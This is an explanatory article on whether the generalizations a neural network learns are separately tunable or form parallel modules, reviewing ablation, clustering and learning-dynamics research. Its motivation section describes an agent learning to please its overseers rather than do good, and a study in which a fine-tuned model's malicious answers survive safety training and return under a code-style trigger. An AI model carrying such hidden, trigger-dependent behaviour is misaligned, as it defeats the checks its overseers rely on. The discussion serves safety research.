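# Can the Generalizations a Neural Network Learns Be Tuned Separately, and Are They Separate Modules?

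## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network learns from examples, and a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. Suppose we train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, on images that each blend a handwritten digit with a coarse pattern of blocks. Every pattern has a label from 0 to 9, and each digit is blended only with patterns of the same label, so a training image labeled 3 contains both a handwritten 3 and a pattern that stands for 3. The network can get the label right by reading the digit, recognizing the pattern, or using both.

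Data like these are *ambiguous*, meaning that two or more rules fit them equally well. The ambiguity causes no problem until the network is given a kind of image that was absent from training, such as a handwritten 3 blended with a pattern that stands for 7. The digit rule gives 3 and the pattern rule gives 7. A *generalization*, or learned rule, is a rule that a network has learned from its training data and applies to inputs outside that data. A network trained on ambiguous data may learn several generalizations, which raises the questions of whether one could weaken the pattern rule without changing the digit rule, and whether the two rules have separate mechanisms inside the network.

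Testing on held-back images does not resolve the ambiguity, because those images have it too. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, consider the set of all functions whose expected error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Any two functions in that set make nearly identical predictions on data of the training kind, so no amount of such data gives a reason to prefer one over the other. In their main example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both score perfectly, and one labeled picture of a cow in the desert would distinguish them. Similarly, in one chest X-ray dataset, many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on patients who have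 not yet been treated.

Small details of training can determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained image, medical and language models repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting point. The resulting networks did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on tests of particular kinds of unfamiliar input. This suggests that different networks learned different rules, but leaves open whether a single network can hold several.

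### Three questions from 2023

Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery took up that possibility in the summer of 2023, in a project for a training program in AI safety research. The digit-and-pattern classifier is theirs. They posed three questions, which in paraphrase run:

1. Do useful neural networks learn several generalizations at the same time, in one training run?
2. If so, can one tune these generalizations independently? More ambitiously, does each belong to a distinct module, with the modules running fully independent algorithms in parallel?
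3. Is there a general recipe for finding the modules, given some guesses about how each should behave, or even without any guesses?

Vaintrob and Panickssery considered it already known that networks learn several rules at once. They pointed out that dog-breed classifiers develop both snout detectors and ear detectors, although either kind would be sufficient if it were good enough. They found it more surprising that networks tend to learn a redundant rule even when a single rule solves the task almost perfectly, as long as the rules are about equally easy to learn.

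Lee and colleagues start from the premise that models typically settle on only one of the possible explanations, usually the one based on the most salient features. This conflicts less with the previous position than it seems to. If the background is much easier to learn than the animal, the condition that both be equally easy to learn isn't met, so we shouldn't expect two strong rules. And a network whose answers nearly always follow the background might still contain a weak animal rule that the background rule outweighs.

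A network's answers on unfamiliar inputs are a poor guide to whether it has learned separate rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that learned to label sequences as true or false from data compatible with either of two rules, an "equal-count" rule and a "nested" rule. Under the nested rule, all the unfamiliar test sequences are false. Only three of the models labeled them all false, and models generally took longer to converge to that rule than to the equal-count rule. A model whose answers fall between the two rules may have learned both, or one muddled rule that resembles neither, and we have to look inside the model to tell which.

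### What is inside a network

A neural network stacks layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Classifiers commonly use minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label, which is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Training repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. On the blended images, progress on either rule lowers the loss.

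A classifier first computes a *logit* for each possible answer, a raw score that can be any number, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of an answer is exp(its logit) divided by the sum of exp(logit) over all the answers. If two parts of a network both contribute to the logits, their contributions add up. Suppose that on the image of a 3 blended with the pattern for 7, one part adds 4 to the logit of 3 because of the digit, another adds 3 to the logit of 7 because of the pattern, and all the other logits stay at zero. The network then gives 3 a probability of about 66% and 7 about 24%. Switching off the pattern part raises the probability of 3 to about 86%. Doubling the pattern part's contribution instead raises the probability of 7 to about 87%.

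The digit part did the same thing in all three cases. Someone who looked only at the probability of 3 would think the digit rule had changed, when only the competition it faced had changed. Any claim about tuning rules separately therefore requires measuring each rule separately, for example on images that contain only its own cue, rather than relying on the network's final answer on images with conflicting cues.

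Transformers contain *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in a text to another. For example, when the model is predicting the next word, a head can bring forward a name that appeared a line earlier. Each layer has several heads and a block of ordinary neurons, which all add their outputs to a running total. After the last layer, the model computes its logits from this total. A *circuit* is the set of components (such as heads and neurons) and connections that together carry out an identified computation.

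Researchers learn what a component does largely by disabling or removing it. *Ablation* means disabling a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and seeing what changes. *Pruning* removes weights or neurons and leaves a *subnetwork*, whose remaining weights are unchanged. Engineers prune models to make them smaller, but a subnetwork that still performs a task also provides evidence about which parts the task needs.

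### Tunable, or modular?

Asking whether a network's rules are independent can mean asking about either of two claims. The weaker claim is that the rules are *independently tunable*, meaning that one can strengthen or weaken a rule without changing the network's other rules. The much stronger claim is that the rules are built as *parallel modules*. A *module* is a part of the network that carries out one function. Modules are parallel if each runs from input to output without using the others' results, and a final step combines their outputs.

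The picture of parallel modules came from Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*. They gave every neuron a position in space and added a penalty to the loss for each connection, equal to its length times the size of its weight. With this penalty, small networks lose most of their connections, and the remaining structure is visible in a drawing. One network trained to compute both x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, split into two parallel modules with no connections between them.

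The network learned different structures on other tasks. For the targets x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², it computed the three squares once and reused them wherever they were needed. For the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)², it first computed the sum under the root and then passed the result to the next step. This is *serial dependence*, where one mechanism uses the output of another. So even a training method that rewards separation produces parallel modules only when the task suits them.

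Liu and colleagues also found parallel modules that were all needed for accurate answers. They trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. It formed three modules whose outputs combine in something like a vote. The network was always right with all three, but removing any one cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%. Parallel modules are therefore not necessarily redundant, and the digit-and-pattern task is a rather special case because either cue is enough to determine the label.

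If a network consisted of parallel modules, tuning would be easy, since one could turn a single module's output up or down. But generalizations that can be tuned separately are not necessarily separate modules. The digit rule and the pattern rule might both depend on the same early neurons that respond to edges, and use different neurons only in the last layers. Someone could then tune each rule separately by adjusting the last layers.

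When one rule depends on the output of another, which is called serial dependence, only the dependent rule can be removed separately. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In one experiment, they took a small transformer that could already count how often a certain letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter, using strings where the two counts always differed by the same amount. A network can do this by keeping the old count and adding a constant. Across their experiments, fine-tuning mostly produced a small addition of this kind, which they call a wrapper, and left the old ability nearly intact. Pruning a few weights or neurons was often enough to remove the wrapper and restore the old behavior. But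 because the wrapper uses the old count, disabling the old counter would also disable the new behavior.

Opposite answers don't prove separate mechanisms either. Lee and colleagues mention the extreme case of a yes-or-no classifier and a second one that always gives the reverse answer. Both use exactly the same features.

A module need not be a set of neurons. Networks often store more features (properties of the input, such as a closed loop in a digit) than they have neurons, which is called *superposition*. Each feature has a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and the directions overlap. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) writes the state of a layer as the sum of every feature's value times its direction, where the number of features can exceed the width of the layer. Silencing one neuron therefore disturbs every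 feature that uses it. Two rules could be separate when described in terms of directions and still look inseparable neuron by neuron, which is why Vaintrob and Panickssery looked for their modules among directions in the space of weights.

### Why a module would be worth finding

Vaintrob and Panickssery wanted to control how a network behaves on untested inputs. Their example was a powerful AI agent trained to make people happy, which might learn to do either what is good for people or what looks good to its overseers. The two rules could lead to the same actions during training. A milder version of this problem already exists in language models that seem honest because they agree with the user.

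The usual way to correct a bad rule is to train the network on more good examples. Vaintrob and Panickssery granted that this works well in practice, but they worried that it might correct the rule only on inputs that resemble the new training data. If the rule had its own module, removing that module would remove the rule on all inputs, including untested ones.

Some direct evidence now supports the worry. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on programming answers with hidden security holes. Such training is known to make models give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers then fine-tuned the model again on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and malicious answers to ordinary test questions fell to about 0.1%. When an added instruction asked for the answer as Python code, as in the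 original bad data, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had never had the bad training.

Those numbers are small and would be weak evidence on their own. The contrast was far larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the harmless chat and the insecure code into a single training set. When insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time under the code-like instruction.

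So a bad rule can survive in a model that passes the standard tests, and the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found suggest one way this could happen. These results don't show that the surviving rule is contained in a module. A single mechanism that responds to how the prompt looks could produce the same percentages, and then it might be impossible to remove the bad rule without damaging the good behavior too. Removing a module would eliminate the bad rule and leave the good one intact only if the module contained all of the bad rule and nothing that the good rule needs.

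Vaintrob and Panickssery answered yes to all three of their questions, including the ambitious versions, "for appropriate networks". They used small networks and chose training data that would make the competing rules easy to tell apart. They described their results as a proof of concept and left an exact definition of independence for a later post.

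## What would count as independence

Two rules in one network can be independent in several senses, and evidence for one sense is often weak evidence for the others. For two rules A and B, it helps to distinguish six criteria, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Separate control: some intervention changes how strongly the network follows A while leaving B alone, and another does the reverse.
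2. Double dissociation: ablating one set of parts removes A and spares B, and ablating another set removes B and spares A.
3. Little overlap: the parts that A needs are mostly not the parts that B needs.
4. No serial dependence: neither rule's mechanism uses the output of the other's.
5. Outputs that add: each rule contributes an amount to the logits that doesn't depend on the other's contribution.
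6. No coupling in training: the way training changes one rule doesn't depend on the state of the other.

The order is only rough, since a network can meet a criterion low on the list and fail one above it.

### Controlling a rule and removing it

Testing for separate control means measuring each rule on its own cue before and after an intervention. For the digit-and-pattern classifier, the cues are plain digits and plain patterns.

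A network with no modules at all can pass this test. Suppose the early layers turn an image into one shared internal state h, and the last layer computes the logit of each label as

α × d(h) + β × p(h),

where d(h) is the evidence for that label from the digit and p(h) is the evidence from the pattern. Halving β halves the pattern's contribution and leaves the digit's exactly as it was, even if d(h) and p(h) depend on the same early neurons and damage there would weaken both rules.

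Double dissociation is more demanding, because it requires removing each rule at an identified place. The idea comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects the mind. In the standard case, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech, and researchers infer that the two areas are relatively independent. Some cognitive scientists include this kind of independence in their definition of a module. *Allocating structure to function*, for example, treats separate modifiability as central to "massive modularity", the theory that the mind has many specialized modules.

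Both halves of a double dissociation are necessary, because a single ablation can seem to remove one rule and spare the other even when its damage is unspecific. For example, an ablation might lower every *margin* (the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's) by 1. If one rule's answers have a margin of 3 and the other's have a margin of 0.5, the first rule will seem untouched and the second will seem to disappear. A second ablation with the opposite result excludes this explanation.

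Even then, the network may have no modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without separable components. For example, suppose neuron X adds 3 to the margin under rule A and 1 under rule B, neuron Y adds 1 under A and 3 under B, and each rule needs a margin of at least 2 to work reliably. Removing X leaves A with 1 and B with 3, so A fails and B works. Removing Y has the opposite effect. This is a double dissociation, even though both neurons serve both rules. Scoring each rule only as working or broken would miss this overlap, but recording the margins would show that each ablation also lowers the other rule's margin by 1.

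Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment with this design, reported in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). For each task, they looked for the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most by estimating the effect of giving a neuron the value it takes on a nearly identical problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. They then made this replacement for one task's neurons while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. The contrast was sharpest for language neurons (20.4% against less than 0.5%) and weaker for social reasoning (7.9% against 2.0%).

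This kind of ablation could make language neurons look irrelevant to arithmetic even if arithmetic needed them. Replacing a neuron's value with its value from a nearly identical problem removes only what differs between the two problems, so a neuron that handles grammar common to both would keep working. However, Han and colleagues got similar results when they set neurons to zero or to their average, so this problem is unlikely to fully explain the findings. A more important limit is that grammar and arithmetic are different tasks, while the digit rule and the pattern rule answer the same question. Separation between domains gives little reason to expect separation between rules of that kind.

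### Counting shared parts

Researchers can also compare the parts directly by listing the components each rule needs and counting how many appear on both lists. In Han and colleagues' models, the overlap between two tasks' most important neurons averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Two random sets of that size would overlap by less than 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance, perhaps partly because the important neurons of all four domains are concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers.

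Low overlap can also mislead because mechanisms with few parts in common may do similar things. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits in five language models. Five of their ten tasks were formal, concerning the form of language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), and five were functional, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Formal circuits shared little with functional ones, but they didn't share especially much with each other either. Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with everything outside the circuit disabled, and found that circuits performed other tasks of their own type better than tasks of the other type.

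Running a circuit alone tests whether it is *sufficient* for a task, while ablating it tests whether it is *necessary*. A claim to have found a rule's module needs evidence of both. If the rule has a backup elsewhere, a circuit may be sufficient without being necessary, and ablating it won't remove the rule. The same two questions apply to subnetworks found with learned masks, which select some of a network's weights and switch off the rest.

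### Why a cluster need not be a function

All of these tests start from known rules or tasks. One can instead group neurons first and ask afterwards what the groups do. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute sizes of the weights are the strengths of the links between them. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. To score a division, Filan and colleagues used the normalized cut, or *n-cut*, which is the sum over all clusters of

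(strength of the links leaving the cluster) / (total link strength of the cluster's neurons).

Twelve disconnected clusters would score 0. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that goes outside it.

Filan and colleagues trained five small networks on handwritten digits, pruned 90% of the weights, and compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. All five networks were more clusterable than every one of their copies, but the difference was small. The average n-cut, which is lower for more clusterable networks, was 8.88 for the trained networks and 9.18 for the shuffled copies. The clusters were far from parallel modules, since about 74% of a typical cluster's link strength went outside the cluster, compared with 77% after shuffling.

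Two of their other experiments bear more directly on networks with several rules. The first compared two datasets of paired digits. In one, both digits in an image were of the same class, so either was enough to determine the label. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the label was the last digit of their sum, so the network needed both. After pruning, all five networks trained on sums were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, but only three of the five trained on matching digits were, so having two sufficient cues didn't produce the clearest clusters. The second experiment mixed handwritten digits with images of vertical lines. The n-cuts fell between those of networks trained on digits and those of networks trained on lines, whereas they should have been lower than both if different regions of a network handled different kinds of image. Filan and colleagues cautioned,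 though, that the line images were quite artificial.

We also can't infer from strong links among neurons what those neurons compute, or whether they compute any one thing. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) disabled the neurons that a cluster had in a single layer, and compared the damage with that from disabling each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many of the clustered groups were important for overall accuracy. But disabling a clustered group rarely hurt some classes much more than others, and in several networks the damage was more even across classes than for random groups. Neurons in the same clustered group did tend to respond to common features of the image. Hod and colleagues presented their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group computes.

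Even when researchers divide a network into modules, the modules may not specialize in different tasks. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained networks with two modules of 25 neurons, each of which saw a different digit. Each module had to recognize its own digit and, roughly speaking, exchange a single bit with the other, indicating whether one digit was odd and the other even. The modules specialized only weakly even when as few as one in nine of the possible connections between them were present. They specialized strongly only when almost all of those connections were absent.

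A different approach is to group neurons that behave alike, whatever their weights. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared several definitions of "alike" in 249 small digit classifiers. *Upstream* definitions group neurons by what drives them, for example by whether their activity rises and falls together across images. *Downstream* definitions group neurons by what they affect, for example by whether small changes in them move the same logits. Definitions of the same type mostly produced similar groups, but there was little agreement between the upstream and downstream groupings.

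The digit-and-pattern task illustrates this disagreement. Suppose one neuron detects a handwritten 3 and another detects a pattern standing for 3. Both raise the logit of 3, so a downstream measure would group them together. An upstream measure based on activity would separate them only on images where the digit and the pattern disagree. In the training images, the digit and the pattern always agree, so the two neurons are active on the same images and appear to be duplicates.

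Actual copying between neurons can also raise modularity scores. Dropout, a training method that silences randomly chosen neurons at each step, increased Lange and colleagues' modularity score more than any other method they tried. They had predicted that it would reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The score rose because the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, so it reflects redundancy and has little to do with separate functions.

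### Measuring interaction

One obvious test of whether two candidate modules interact fails in the simplest possible case if we measure damage by the loss. In this test, we remove each module alone, then remove both, and check whether the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages.

Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and two completely separate modules each add 2 to the correct answer's margin. The loss is ln(1 + e^−margin).

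| | Margin | Loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modules working | 4 | 0.018 | |
| One removed | 2 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0.693 | 0.675 |

Twice the single damage is 0.218, and the joint damage is about three times that, although the modules never interact. This happens because the loss is nearly flat at large margins and gets steeper as the margin shrinks. The excess is even more pronounced in accuracy. The network is always right with either module alone and can only guess with neither, so each ablation by itself leaves accuracy unchanged, while both together lower it by 50 percentage points. The margin correctly reflects the modules' independence, because removing either one lowers it by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4.

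Measuring only the loss can also hide a dependence between modules. Suppose that the second module depends on the first, and that its contribution drops from 2 to 0.23 when the first is missing. Removing the first module now leaves a margin of 0.23 and raises the loss by 0.566. Removing the second raises it by 0.109, as before. These increases sum to 0.675, the same as the joint damage, so the modules would look independent to anyone who measured only the loss. But the separate removals reduce the margin by 3.77 and 2, while removing both reduces it by only 4. Interactions should therefore be measured in logits, and extra joint damage in loss or accuracy doesn't by itself show that one mechanism depends on another.

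Logits show that components interact, but to find out which depends on which, we have to trace the paths between them. In the last example, removing the first module lowered the logit by 3.77, of which 2 was direct and 1.77 came through the second module. An ordinary ablation measures only the total. In most transformers, though, the input to each component is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, which is why Hanna and colleagues can treat each connection as a separate item in a circuit. A researcher can change what the second module receives from the first while leaving the first module's direct contribution to the logits in place. If the second module's output changes, it depends on the first. The letter counters that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned would presumably fail this test of independence, because the new count was the old count plus a constant.

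A path test can also miss dependence, since it covers only the connections that someone thought to alter. Outputs that don't add don't always indicate serial dependence. In some of Béna and Goodman's networks, each module has its own output and the larger output determines the answer. If two modules each produce a margin of 2 and a final step takes the larger, removing either one leaves the margin unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 2. The modules don't use each other's results and interact only in the final step.

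### Coupling in training

The two modules that each add 2 to the margin pass every test so far, but they still affect each other's training. The size of a training step depends on how steeply the loss falls as the margin grows, which is 1/(1 + e^margin). With only one module working, the margin is 2 and the slope is 0.119. With both, the margin is 4 and the slope is 0.018. So once one module has learned its rule, the other's training signal is less than a sixth as strong, even though they share no neurons and exchange no information.

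One can test whether two rules are coupled by training one of them twice, once with the other present and once with it frozen or absent, and comparing the results. A difference doesn't show that the rules share machinery, because a common loss alone can produce one. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two formulas with no common inputs, and it comes closer to being uncoupled. Each formula had its own output and error, so once the two halves of the network had separated, errors in one didn't affect the other.

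Modules can also come to rely on each other during training. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided layers of an image classifier into groups of neurons and rewarded the network for concentrating each image's activity in one group. When all the groups stayed active during training, they specialized in different kinds of image but still relied on one another. The groups learned to work alone only when the researchers switched off all but the most active one at each training step. A group therefore counts as an independent module only if it still works without the others, however selective its activity is.

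### Which criteria imply which

Some kinds of independence do imply others. If the complete circuits for two rules, from the input to the logits, share no parts, then neither rule can use the other's output, because the parts that produce that output would belong to both circuits. Removing either circuit therefore leaves the other intact, which is double dissociation. Double dissociation in turn implies some separate control, since each rule can be removed without removing the other, but ablation doesn't show that either rule can be strengthened separately.

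These implications fail for incomplete circuits. If we listed the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of two rules, the lists could have no neurons in common even if one rule used the other's output through a neuron too minor for either list. A few simple designs show that most of the reverse implications also fail.

| Design | Separate control | Double dissociation | Little overlap | No serial dependence | Outputs add | No coupling in training |
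|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, separate losses | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate modules, one loss | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Separate modules, larger output wins, one loss | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shared early layers, separate final weights, one loss | yes | only at the final weights | no | yes | yes | no |
| New rule built on the output of an old one | new rule only | no | no | no | no | no |

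The design with shared early layers matters most for judging experiments, because an experimenter who adjusted only the final weights could not discover that the rules share most of their computation.

### Inputs, units and the strength of the intervention

Independence is always relative to the inputs tested, the units chosen and the size of the intervention. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the inputs matter. It describes sets of attention heads whose removal was meant to make a model's answers resemble those of people with a condition such as Broca's aphasia, as judged by a classifier. Each model and condition in the comparison had one set for a "Cinderella" task and another for a "sandwich" task. Only one of the 18 sets had the intended effect on both tasks, and removing only the heads shared by the two sets never worked on either task.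 Someone who had tested only one task might have concluded that its set of heads was the module for the impaired ability.

The choice of unit matters when rules occupy directions instead of particular neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values 5 and 1, and later layers read the digit rule from their sum, 6, and the pattern rule from their difference, 4. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, which disrupts both rules. Subtracting 3 from each neuron instead gives 2 and −2, so the sum is 0 and the difference is still 4. This separation is exact, but it can only be approximate when a layer represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), because the layer can't have more perpendicular directions than neurons. Other researchers use the network's weights as units. Some compare the weight directions to which each rule is most sensitive (Hessian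 overlap), and others test whether a change in weights made for one task affects only that task's inputs (weight disentanglement).

Different units may also partly explain why Han and colleagues found substantial sharing among language tasks when Hanna and colleagues didn't. Han and colleagues compared individual neurons, whereas Hanna and colleagues compared larger components and the connections between them. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't single out the choice of unit as the cause.

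Two rules may be independent under small changes but not under large ones. Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of two modules, each equal to 2, and replaces any negative total with zero. Lowering either output by 1 reduces the total from 4 to 3, and lowering both reduces it to 2, so the effects add. Lowering either output by 3 reduces the total to 1, but lowering both gives −2, which the neuron replaces with 0. The joint effect is then 4, although the separate effects sum to 6. Han and colleagues selected neurons using estimates based on derivatives, which describe small changes and can miss this interaction, so they checked their selections with actual ablations.

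Very strong interventions can also give misleading results. Hanna and colleagues point out that a component's output is seldom zero in normal operation, so setting it to zero may give later components inputs unlike any they received in training. A second rule may then fail because of the unfamiliar input, not because it depends on the removed part. Replacing the output with its average value is less disruptive, though the average can still be unusual. Using the component's output from another real input mostly avoids the problem.

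## How separate solutions form and compete during training

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a network's weights only to reduce the loss and has no built-in bias toward modules. If a trained network contains separate rules, the separation has to come from the data, the starting weights or the layout of the network. Theorists have worked out when separate rules form in some very simple networks.

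### When parts of the data are learned independently

A *deep linear network* has several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. It can only compute linear functions, but its learning is still nonlinear, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analyzed a network of this kind with one hidden layer, trained to minimize squared error. They divided the data into *modes*. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. (The modes come from the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation matrix, and the strengths are its singular values.)

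In general, the modes interact. The input and output weights of one mode reinforce each other, while the weights of different modes push one another toward different directions among the hidden neurons. Saxe and colleagues then made two assumptions. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the directions of the other modes. The interaction is then zero and stays zero throughout training. If a is the size of a mode's weights into the hidden layer and b is the size of its weights out of it, they obey

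τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ depends only on the learning rate. Neither equation mentions any other mode.

The product u = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned. If a and b start equal, then τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), so u rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. The network learns stronger modes sooner. Starting from u = 0.001, it takes 1.9τ to learn half of a mode of strength 2, and 3.5τ to learn half of a mode of strength 1.

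These modes meet the criterion of no coupling in training, even though they may all use the same hidden neurons. The solution is also a reasonable approximation when the second assumption fails. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights followed the theoretical curves closely, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

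However, a single mode can combine two rules when the training data don't distinguish between them. Suppose the correct answer y is either 1 or −1, and two cues, x₁ and x₂, both equal y in every training example. The cues are perfectly correlated, which violates the first assumption, and the data contain only one mode, x₁ + x₂. A linear network that starts from tiny weights learns to compute (x₁ + x₂)/2, using a single direction in its hidden layer for both cues. When the cues conflict, its output is about zero. If the second cue is twice as large (x₂ = 2y), the network learns (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 instead, and the second cue supplies four fifths of the answer.

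Cutting a cue's input connections would still remove it from this network, but the two cues are indistinguishable from the hidden layer onward. The theory therefore predicts that unrelated parts of the data are learned independently, but it does not predict this for two cues that always agree. A nonlinear network could still develop separate detectors for a digit and a pattern, but something outside this theory would have to keep them separate.

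### Races between shared and separate pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extended the theory by adding *gates*, which switch parts of a linear network on or off depending on the input. The gates let the network compute nonlinear functions. The researchers set the gates by hand, and the network learns only its weights.

The theory follows each *pathway*, a sequence of connections from an input to an output. Learning in a pathway is driven by an error term, which equals the input-output relationship in the data for which that pathway is switched on, minus the part that all the pathways to the same output already supply. A pathway therefore learns only what the others have left unexplained. Two pathways that are never on for the same input don't compete in this way, although they may share weights.

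To compare shared and separate pathways, Saxe and colleagues used a task with M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. The network has to connect any input group to any output group, which makes M² possible routes, and the mapping is the same for every route. It could learn a dedicated pathway for each route, or send many routes through the same hidden weights. If P routes go through each hidden pathway, the equations for learning are

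τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₂B₁(S − B₂B₁²D) and τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁²(S − B₂B₁²D),

where B₁ describes the weights in the outer layers, B₂ describes the hidden weights, and S and D come from the data. With M = 10, moving from no sharing (P = 1) to complete sharing (P = 100) makes weights of a given size grow 10 times as fast in the outer layers and 100 times as fast in the hidden layer. This is because a shared weight learns from every route that uses it. When both kinds of pathway are available in one network, the shared one usually removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown.

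Shared pathways win this race only if training covers enough of the routes and the starting weights are small. When training covers only a few routes, sharing brings little gain in speed. With M = 10, shared pathways won reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes, and the network then also handled routes it had never been trained on. Networks that started from large weights fit the trained routes just as well, but they kept a different representation for each input group and failed on the untrained routes. Saxe and colleagues found the same two conditions with gated networks trained on rotated and scrambled versions of standard image datasets.

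Sharing also requires that the routes have something in common. Handwritten digits and block patterns look different, so their detectors can share little beyond simple features such as edges. But both cues require the same step of turning evidence for "3" into a higher logit for 3. If the theory carries over to ordinary networks, which set their own "gates", the two rules might have partly separate detectors and then merge in the later layers. Adjusting only the last layers would then be a poor way to tune the rules separately.

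### What sharing costs

Shared pathways are quick to learn but make it harder to do several tasks at once. In *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017) derived this trade-off for a gated network with M kinds of input and M kinds of response. If the network can perform at most Q tasks simultaneously, the number of training steps t that it needs to learn all the tasks obeys

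t² ∝ Q/M.

With M = 9, a network that can do nine tasks at once takes three times as long to learn as a network that can do only one.

Sharing a representation between tasks causes crosstalk. Suppose a network names the color of a shape in one task and points toward its color in another. If both tasks use the same hidden representation of color, starting the first also partly activates the second, which interferes with any other task that requires pointing. Musslick and colleagues tested this in ordinary networks with learned weights, training 100 networks in each of six environments. The more input features the tasks had in common, the more similar their internal representations became, and the worse the networks did two tasks at once.

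Two tasks with different inputs and different outputs can still interfere if a third task uses the input of one and the output of the other. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) represented tasks as a graph, connecting any two that were linked in this way or that shared an input or an output. They predicted that the most tasks a network can do at once is the size of the largest set with no connections among them. This prediction matched the performance of 480 trained networks almost perfectly. Comparing rules two at a time can therefore miss an interaction that depends on a third.

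How a network practices its tasks affects which solution it learns. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) found the same trade-off in deeper networks for a simulated drone, which had to locate or classify objects using either an image or a GPS position. Training on one task at a time generally produces shared representations. Training on several tasks at once produces separate representations, because crosstalk between the tasks then causes errors, so training removes it.

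Ambiguous data make the network use both rules at once but don't pressure it to reduce crosstalk between them. When an image blends a 3 with the pattern for 3, any crosstalk between the digit rule and the pattern rule still supports the answer 3, so the network isn't penalized for it. Training would penalize crosstalk only if it included images with conflicting cues or required a separate answer for each cue.

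### How the loss couples separate modules

A short derivation gives the exact form of the coupling that a shared loss creates between separate modules. Suppose modules A and B, with weights θ_A and θ_B, each add their own contribution to the logits. Let J_A and J_B be the matrices of derivatives of the logits with respect to θ_A and θ_B. Let **p** be the vector of probabilities the network gives to the possible answers, and let **e** be the vector with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others.

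For the usual classifier loss, the derivative with respect to the logits is **p** − **e**. The gradient for module A, which determines how its weights change, is therefore

J_Aᵀ(**p** − **e**).

J_A doesn't depend on module B, but **p** does, because B contributes to the logits. Differentiating again, this time with respect to B's weights, gives

J_Aᵀ(diag(**p**) − **pp**ᵀ)J_B,

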